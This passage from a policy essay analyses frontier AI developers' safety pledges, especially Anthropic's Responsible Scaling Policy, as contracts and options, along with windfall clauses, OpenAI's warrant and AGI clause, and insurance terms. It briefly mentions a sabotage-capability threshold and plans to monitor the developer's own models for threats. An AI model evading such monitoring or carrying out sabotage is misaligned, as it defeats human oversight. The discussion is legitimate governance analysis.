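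The worked example already allowed for harm that rivals would cause anyway. Anthropic's argument also counts the safety research lost during a pause. In the serious case, where the harm is 10, a pause avoids only 5 if half the harm would happen anyway. If the pause also set back research that would have prevented more than 5 of harm elsewhere, the public would be worse off even before counting the developer's lost gain. The policy gives no figures for this. The argument seems stronger for a pause of a year, which could make a developer lose its place at the frontier, than for one of a few weeks.

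*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Slowing down together would remove the problem Anthropic describes, but it does not settle whether a company should keep its own promise in the meantime.

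Critics thought Anthropic should have kept the commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the policy closely believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favorable. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. It also saw value in the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though both still rely largely on the company's own account. But it raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

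One defense of the change bears on the choice between forwards and options. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had also always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

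If that account is right, Anthropic held an option to leave its 2023 promise from the first day, so the promise was never a forward. The penalty for leaving was whatever damage it did to the company's reputation. This is a good answer to the charge of breach, but a weaker one to the charge that the company let people believe the promise was more binding.

The penalty for breaking the promise also seems to have been too small to make Anthropic keep it. After the company gave up its original promise in February, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from a safety community that Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).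 Investors might have paid more if Anthropic had kept its original promise, but the change did not drive them away.

### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). It has four capability thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D), which could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

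Anthropic can meet the R&D threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which makes progress ninefold overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, making it 81-fold (9 × 9).

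Anthropic has revised this trigger twice since February. In version 3.0, the trigger was a model's ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 requires the pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year, would now be only threefold without AI tools, and remains ninefold with them. AI has then doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The company says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may simply continue. The change may well be sensible, but Anthropic could make it without the agreement of any counterparty.

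Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its plan as a company has five parts:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, subject to outside review

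None of these is a pause, and the plan sets no deadline. The recommendations for the industry are much harder to meet. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive and hackers backed by leading states, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to wait until it can make that argument.

One approval rule comes closer to an option held by a counterparty. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose the same risks anyway, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can therefore withhold approval when a developer is most tempted to excuse itself. But the company's own experts draft the report and its chief executive reviews and approves it, so insiders have considerable influence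 over whether that argument appears to play a major role.

The trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, states that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, which gives it some indirect influence. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read an earlier version as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

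Changes to the policy can take effect the day Anthropic publishes them, so Anthropic is less firmly bound than the Arkansas oil company that had to give ten days' notice before canceling its lease. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

The remaining promises to delay in version 3.4 are in Appendix A, which contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed the R&D threshold.

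| Situation | Anthropic's duty | When a delay may end |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and deployment as needed | When it has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed | When it matches them, as far as it can tell |
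| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard | No delay is necessarily required |

The commitment to pause when in the lead makes economic sense. In the worked example, pausing stopped being worthwhile when rivals would cause much of the harm anyway. A developer that is far ahead can prevent more of the harm by pausing, and loses less to competitors while paused.

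The weakness of Anthropic's commitment to delay is its exit clause, which limits the developer's loss more reliably than it limits the danger. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic were four months ahead and considered any lead above two months significant, its duty to delay would end after about two months if rivals advanced at their usual pace, however dangerous the model still was.

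This is the knock-out described earlier, with the developer deciding whether it has been triggered. The test also depends on what the developer believes rather than on facts an outsider could establish. An outsider might catch a false statement about a rival's release date, but would find it much harder to show that a developer did not believe what it said about its lead.

The clause also reverses the burden of proof in METR's proposed escape clause, which holds a developer to its pledge unless it has strong reason to think that others are moving ahead. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an even chance that a rival will soon have a comparable model. It would have to pause under METR's wording, because it lacks strong reason to think that others are moving ahead, but it could proceed under Appendix A, because it lacks clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic expects such uncertainty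 to be common, since it writes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. If there were five, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the condition would hold only about 33 percent of the time. If every developer made this promise, none would have to move first, so they could all be careful or all be careless without anyone breaking the promise. The commitment does give a rival some reason to publish its safety evidence, because doing so could oblige Anthropic to match the rival's safeguards.

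Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is an option held by the developer with a strike price of zero, because Anthropic would pay nothing to exercise it. Anthropic would have the same right without any policy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and proposals for joint limits

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from the board.

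The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. As written, this exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because a rival must already have released a system and the safeguards stay in place if the evidence is unclear. Having to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is also a small deterrent to making it. But OpenAI still decides whether it has met its own conditions.

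The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches a "critical capability level". It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. The company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. This condition does not specify how many others would be enough, so it left Google DeepMind with more freedom than OpenAI's conditions left OpenAI.

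If each company's promise depends on the others, a joint agreement is the obvious solution, because each developer's promise could be the consideration for the rest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is not an enforceable agreement of this kind. It has no penalties, so a developer that ignored it would lose only whatever goodwill it had gained by supporting it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company.

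OpenAI's leaders have proposed something more like a trigger. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

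The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is closer to a wheat price than anything in the companies' policies, because an outsider with access to the model could calculate it. But Kaplan objected, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the yardstick would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. When a payment or duty depends on a number a company can influence, the company may manipulate that number, as the paper mill did when it inflated its electricity baseline.

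For now this is an invitation to negotiate. Nobody has promised anything, and competitors that agree to slow down also risk antitrust claims.

### A threshold met in a stock market filing

Anthropic disclosed in the documents for its stock market listing that it had met the R&D threshold. In the original filing, on October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

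Investors can sue over material falsehoods in such a filing, but nobody has a similar right under the safety policy. That may be why the news appeared there, though Anthropic has not said so. If so, securities law did more than the pledge to make the trigger public.

A day before the filing, the company had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the assessment covers one existing model, while the filing concerns the company's future research.

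The date of the crossing is also uncertain. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models at that date were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

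A contract with large sums attached to that line would probably have ended in a lawsuit. METR had better access than most outside judges could expect, but the public still cannot check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, and the November determination rests on those forecasts. A trigger based on forecasts can give earlier warning than one based on results, but it is much harder for a counterparty to verify.

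Meeting the threshold brought the five-part plan into effect, and Anthropic had already made progress on it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6, ahead of its self-imposed deadline of January 1, 2027, the company met its goal of matching or beating outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. The comparison covered the filters that block help with biological weapons, and Anthropic assessed the results itself.

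The filing also raises a question about Appendix A that Anthropic does not appear to have answered. If the company expects its future models to double the pace of progress, it may "imminently" have a highly capable model. One duty to delay would then apply only if there were clear evidence that nobody else will soon build one. Such evidence is hard to find if American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said. The other duty applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. On the company's own description of the race, probably neither duty applies.

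Since 2024, Anthropic's earlier policy had included a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development, and the company still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The two thresholds are worded differently, so the comparison is not exact, but the old policy would probably have required more after a similar finding: Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop. The company replaced that promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new threshold, which fits the prediction that a duty to pause becomes less attractive as the trigger approaches.

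### The six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ortutay reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision, and that Amodei wanted the company to hold itself to a higher standard.

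Anthropic does not appear to have linked the delay to the threshold. The paragraph announcing the delay, which StanislavKrym quotes, mentions neither the threshold nor the Responsible Scaling Policy. A connection is possible, because the two events were close in time and better security and alignment are also aims of the plan for the threshold. But the policy did not require a delay at that point, and Anthropic did not say it was obliged to delay.

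The delay therefore looks like a developer exercising its option. In the worked example, a developer with that option pauses only when it gives up little, and there is some evidence that the company gave up little by pausing here. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because the company's other research continues.

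Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei's essay also proposed legislation, so the rise does not measure investors' reaction to the delay alone.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the company may lose revenue that a model of AI capabilities does not include. He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. An option held by the developer permits either choice.

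The same essay promises more precisely that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on improving future models. This shorter wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it repeats with each new model. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept to it throughout, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

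These estimates show that a pledge's effect depends heavily on how it defines a pause. A developer could fulfill its contract by delaying a training run for six weeks, yet barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait "as an experiment", so it can presumably drop the policy at any time.

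Lifland also doubts that capability thresholds are the right basis for slowing down. Amodei wants to block models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would have no trigger to dispute, but it would restrict companies from the first day, so it would lack much of the appeal that an if-then commitment has for people who think the danger is remote.

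### Options without a contract

In the table below, the company judges every trigger itself. The last column is an interpretation.

| Pledge | Main duty | Way out | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Revise the policy | Worded as a forward, but in effect a developer's option |
| Anthropic's plan at the R&D threshold | Security research, logging, testing and reports | Revise the policy | Forward for modest duties, with no exit fee |
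| Anthropic's Appendix A, when in the lead | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained | Stop believing in the lead, or revise the policy | Developer's option with a knock-out |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days without using a new model to improve later ones | End the experiment | Developer's option |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level | Adjust the requirements after a rival's unsafe release, under stated conditions | Forward with a knock-out, which the developer judges |
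| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards at critical capability levels | Point to other companies that have not adopted them | Developer's option |

"Developer's option" is a loose description of any of these promises. Unlike the holder of a real put, the developers have paid no premium and can collect no strike price, so no second party has any obligation. Since the developers can also rewrite their policies when they choose, a court would probably regard the promises as illusory. Any legal force the promises have comes from other sources, such as state laws or liability for false statements to investors.

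The White House Accord and the Altman and Brockman proposal are even further from being contracts. The accord has no remedy for a breach, and the proposal has no parties, agreed limits or judge. However, a joint limit could require several developers to stop at the same point, and Anthropic says it will promise stronger safeguards only on that condition.

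## Contracts that divide the gains from AI

Developers hesitate to pause alone largely because a rival may take the gains they give up. Some contracts deal with those gains by specifying in advance who will receive exceptional AI profits or control the technology if a company succeeds beyond a stated point.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Its rough threshold for a windfall is annual pre-tax profits of 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The money would go to the contract's counterparty, a "distributor", which would spend it for the common good. The illustrative payment schedule works like income tax brackets.

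| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

When "The Windfall Clause" was written, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under its terms. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, below the 0.1 percent threshold. The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit.

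Once the contract is signed, the company must pay when the clause is triggered, and the distributor has no reason to refuse the money. In that respect, the clause is a forward with a trigger. Its payoffs are less symmetrical than a forward's, though, because the distributor never owes the company anything in a bad year. They more closely resemble those of an automatically exercised call option that the company has written on its own profits.

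If the company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance at signing of earning the $5 trillion, the clause has an expected cost of about $488 million. A purely profit-seeking company would decline to pay if it could decide afterward, and the distributor would get nothing. The right to decline is therefore worth about $488 million at signing and about $488 billion when the profits arrive.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this low initial cost allows the directors of an American company to sign without breaching their duty to the corporation, especially if the promise wins goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

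The schedule also gives the company little reason to avoid earning more, since the company keeps at least half of each extra dollar. The 1 percent bracket roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. Small early payments would make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. But a company that spent everything it earned on computing power would owe nothing, however powerful it became. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause starts to work only after AI has caused extreme concentration of wealth.

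### When rivals would sign

A promise to give away profits might also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to an older model of an AI race. Each firm has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

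In the model, "enmity" is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. The leader is therefore more careful when its lead is bigger or enmity is lower.

With a windfall clause, the winner gives part of the prize to good causes that every firm values to some extent. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the leader has less reason to cut corners. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both firms value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they win and keep, a pledge of about 71 percent of the prize is just enough to raise safety to 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40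 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of the prize, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous, such as when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer. In their version, the clause is a competitor-contingent commitment that takes effect only if every competitor signs. No firm then risks being the only one to give its winnings away, but a single holdout can block the arrangement.

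They also argue that a firm that signed early would rarely want to withdraw once it learned who was ahead. The model supports this less than it first appears to. A leader whose lead is larger than the enmity would choose full safety anyway, so it would pay under the clause and get nothing in return. Under the model's formulas, this happens in about 56 percent of two-firm races at the paper's standard settings.

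Another difficulty is that the winner owes the money only after the race has ended without disaster, when the winner would do better to keep everything. The model explains why firms might want an enforceable clause but assumes that somebody can enforce it.

### Collecting from a very rich company

The distributor might have to collect from the richest company in history. Bova and colleagues note the concern that such a company could become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Even without that power, it might gain by defaulting. If it expected legal costs of $1 billion and a 60 percent chance that a court would make it pay the $488 billion, defaulting would cost it about $294 billion on average, which is less than paying in full.

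Once the profits appear in the company's accounts, the distributor has a claim for a definite sum. A breach before the windfall is harder to remedy. For example, the company might sell its technology to a buyer that never signed the clause. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if they consider the chance too speculative. Before the windfall, a claim that the company would soon earn 1 percent of world output might sound absurd. Courts are also reluctant to order performance if that would force the company to break a contract with a buyer that acted in good faith.

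Careful drafting could help, though each solution has a weakness:

- The contract could name experts to estimate the value of the lost windfall, but the company would want skeptics on the panel.
- Both sides could declare at signing that a windfall is not a remote possibility. A court might treat the enormous damages that followed as a penalty.
- The distributor could give something of value in return for the promise. This would make an order to perform possible, but not certain.
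- The company could promise shares instead of cash. English courts regard some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over, but a company could still move its technology elsewhere first.

### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

OpenAI already has a contract that promises shares. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the for-profit company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a set price. The foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount grows with the price.

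If a 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion, the whole company is worth $500 billion, and a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. If the warrant works in a common way, the foundation would receive shares equal in value to its profit from exercising it. This would be 20 percent of the shares the warrant covers at 12.5 times the original price, and half of them at 20 times. If the price passed the target in 2035 but fell back below it by 2040, the foundation would apparently receive nothing.

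The warrant is a call option held by the foundation, and OpenAI must honor it. Like the windfall clause, it transfers money only after exceptional success. A share price is harder to hold down than profit, because investors may value a company highly even when it spends all its income. But the warrant has a set price, while the windfall clause adjusts to the size of the world economy. With 3 percent inflation for 15 years, a tenfold rise in the share price would be only about a 6.4-fold rise in real terms.

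Outsiders cannot tell how much of the upside the warrant transfers, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers (PitchBook, 2026). A tax filing gives a partial answer. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. OpenAI may disclose more if it sells shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed draft documents.

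The foundation may have given up a lot for the warrant. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits. He thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's description of the new structure emphasizes the warrant, but outsiders can't judge whether it makes up the difference without knowing how many shares it covers.

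The foundation also controls the company. It appoints and can replace every director through special shares, which Fortune (2026) calls Class N stock, and its safety committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices. The body best placed to order a pause therefore has a large financial interest in the company's growth. This need not make it reckless, because the warrant depends on the share price in 2040. A catastrophe could wipe out that price, while a pause of a few months might barely affect it. The directors also hold the stake for a charity, not for themselves. But the foundation would lose a great deal of money if a long pause let competitors take OpenAI's market.

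### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft once contained a trigger based on capability. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies".

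OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, since it would then keep its most valuable technology. Under the early terms, no outside panel had to confirm the declaration. The clause was therefore close to an option for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights, limited mainly by the definition of AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly made that definition much stricter, counting AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to measure than a comparison with human workers, but whether a system can earn that sum is still a forecast.

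In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also reduced the effects of such a declaration. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models that OpenAI designated as AGI, which the original deal had not covered (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, if that access had not already expired in 2030.

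The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process had not changed, but two months later they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20 percent and the companies have not disclosed the cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone, so a finding of AGI now appears to have no effect on the companies' agreement.

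The cap on Microsoft's revenue share has the opposite effect of a windfall clause. OpenAI's payments stop once they reach the cap, so exceptional gains go to OpenAI's shareholders. Microsoft is one of the largest, with a stake of roughly 27 percent when OpenAI restructured.

This history is a warning for pledges that depend on a capability. OpenAI and Microsoft, with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, first tied the AGI trigger to money, then added an outside judge, and finally removed the trigger. They may have had other reasons, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and Microsoft said the new terms would bring greater predictability. Even so, both preferred fixed dates and a cap to a contract that depended on recognizing AGI. A safety pledge can't switch to fixed dates as easily, because the pause might come before or after the danger.

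### Agreeing early or waiting

Rivals can most easily agree to share the gains from a risky contest while neither knows who will win. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both care about proportional gains, so that going from 1 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each. An even split would give each about 5,000. But a side that thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 percent prefers the gamble to an even split.

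The argument is weaker for companies. A shareholder who cares only about expected profit values an even chance of 10,000 at about 5,000, so the split brings no gain. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in one company are probably more cautious. For everyone else, a better reason to sign early comes from Bova and colleagues' model, where sharing the prize makes a disaster less likely.

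The main argument for waiting is that people may give away something very valuable before they understand it. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s Russia's government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Early promises may also be unenforceable, since common law courts generally do not recognize the transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

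Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent of their eventual claim, and creating ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. With these safeguards, it favors allowing at least some early deals. It considers agreements between major powers the most promising, but also the hardest to achieve. An agreement could expire and leave later terms to be negotiated, though the parties might race for a stronger bargaining position before then.

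Parties can also sign now and leave some decisions for later. O'Keefe argues in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that agreements about advanced AI are difficult because the parties may not know which outcome will occur, what outcomes are possible, or what an unfamiliar world will be like. He recommends that the parties agree to be bound by certain later decisions, within limits they set at the start.

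An option is the simplest contract for dividing the gains from AI, but it only lets the holder accept or reject existing terms. The parties could add a duty to renegotiate, but they might fail to agree. Experts or arbitrators could set the new terms instead, as long as the contract gives them a standard to apply. O'Keefe describes a 1981 case in which a court refused to enforce a promise by a publisher and an author to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had no way to measure those efforts.

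This suggests fixing the division of profits early and leaving the harder judgments to an outside body. A percentage works whether the profits turn out large or small. "AGI" meant something different in 2019 than in 2023, so a contract that uses such a term needs someone to interpret it later. The 2025 panel was meant to do this, but the companies dropped the clause before anyone had to use it.

### Would sharing the gains make a pause easier?

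A developer that must share its gains from AI has less to lose by pausing, but none of these contracts requires a pause. OpenAI could honor its agreements with the foundation and Microsoft while training any model it liked.

Suppose the developer in the worked example had to give away 20 percent of whatever it gained by proceeding after the trigger, but could keep the whole strike price of $5 billion. In the serious case, its gain from proceeding would fall from $6 billion to $4.8 billion. A developer with an option would then choose to pause, and the combined expected result would improve from a loss of $0.5 billion to a gain of $0.7 billion. In the severe case, its gain would fall from $20 billion to $16 billion, so it would still proceed unless it had to give away more than 75 percent. Under a forward, the exit fee needed to keep the developer from leaving in the severe case would fall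 from $15 billion to $11 billion.

The windfall clause as written would not have this effect today. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so a company owes nothing on at least its first $100 billion of annual profit. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit. A profit-sharing contract meant to support a pause would need a much lower threshold, which would make it more expensive to sign.

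The clause also would not compensate a developer that paused while a rival took its customers, because the rival's donations would go to good causes. Rivals could promise to share profits with each other, so that whoever paused received part of the winner's gains, but competition authorities might well object.

If the body that can require a pause also receives a share of the profits, a pause costs it money. The OpenAI Foundation is already in that position, and the US government could be too. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reported on a possible transfer in July. A 5 percent stake would be a weak incentive compared with a government's other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but a larger one could make it reluctant to act on an uncertain warning. Sending the money to a distributor with no say over the pause would avoid this conflict of interest.

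## Commitments to insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when a model causes harm, so it has a financial reason to want a pause, unlike a body that shares the developer's profits. It also has a contract that a court will enforce, and it can ask the developer questions before anything goes wrong.

### The options inside an insurance policy

An insurance policy resembles an option held by the insured company. The company pays a premium and may claim, up to a limit, if a covered loss occurs. The insurer must then pay, even if it regrets selling the policy. But the insurer may refuse a claim if the company has broken a condition of the policy, such as keeping a warehouse's sprinklers working. Many policies also let the insurer cancel after giving notice.

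Insurers want these rights because a company may take less care when someone else bears its losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the potential for moral hazard grows with the size of the cover. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Those efforts include monitoring customers, charging riskier customers more and refusing claims from those who break the terms.

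The table shows how a policy could include a pause or a safeguard. These are possible terms, not quotations from existing policies.

| Term in the policy | If the developer proceeds anyway | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Cover applies only if the developer pauses at the trigger | The insurer may refuse the claim or cancel | Developer's option, with the lost cover as an exit fee |
| The developer promises the insurer that it will pause | The insurer may sue for damages | Forward with an exit fee |
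| The insurer may require a pause, in return for a lower premium | The insurer may sue, or ask for an order to perform | Counterparty's option |

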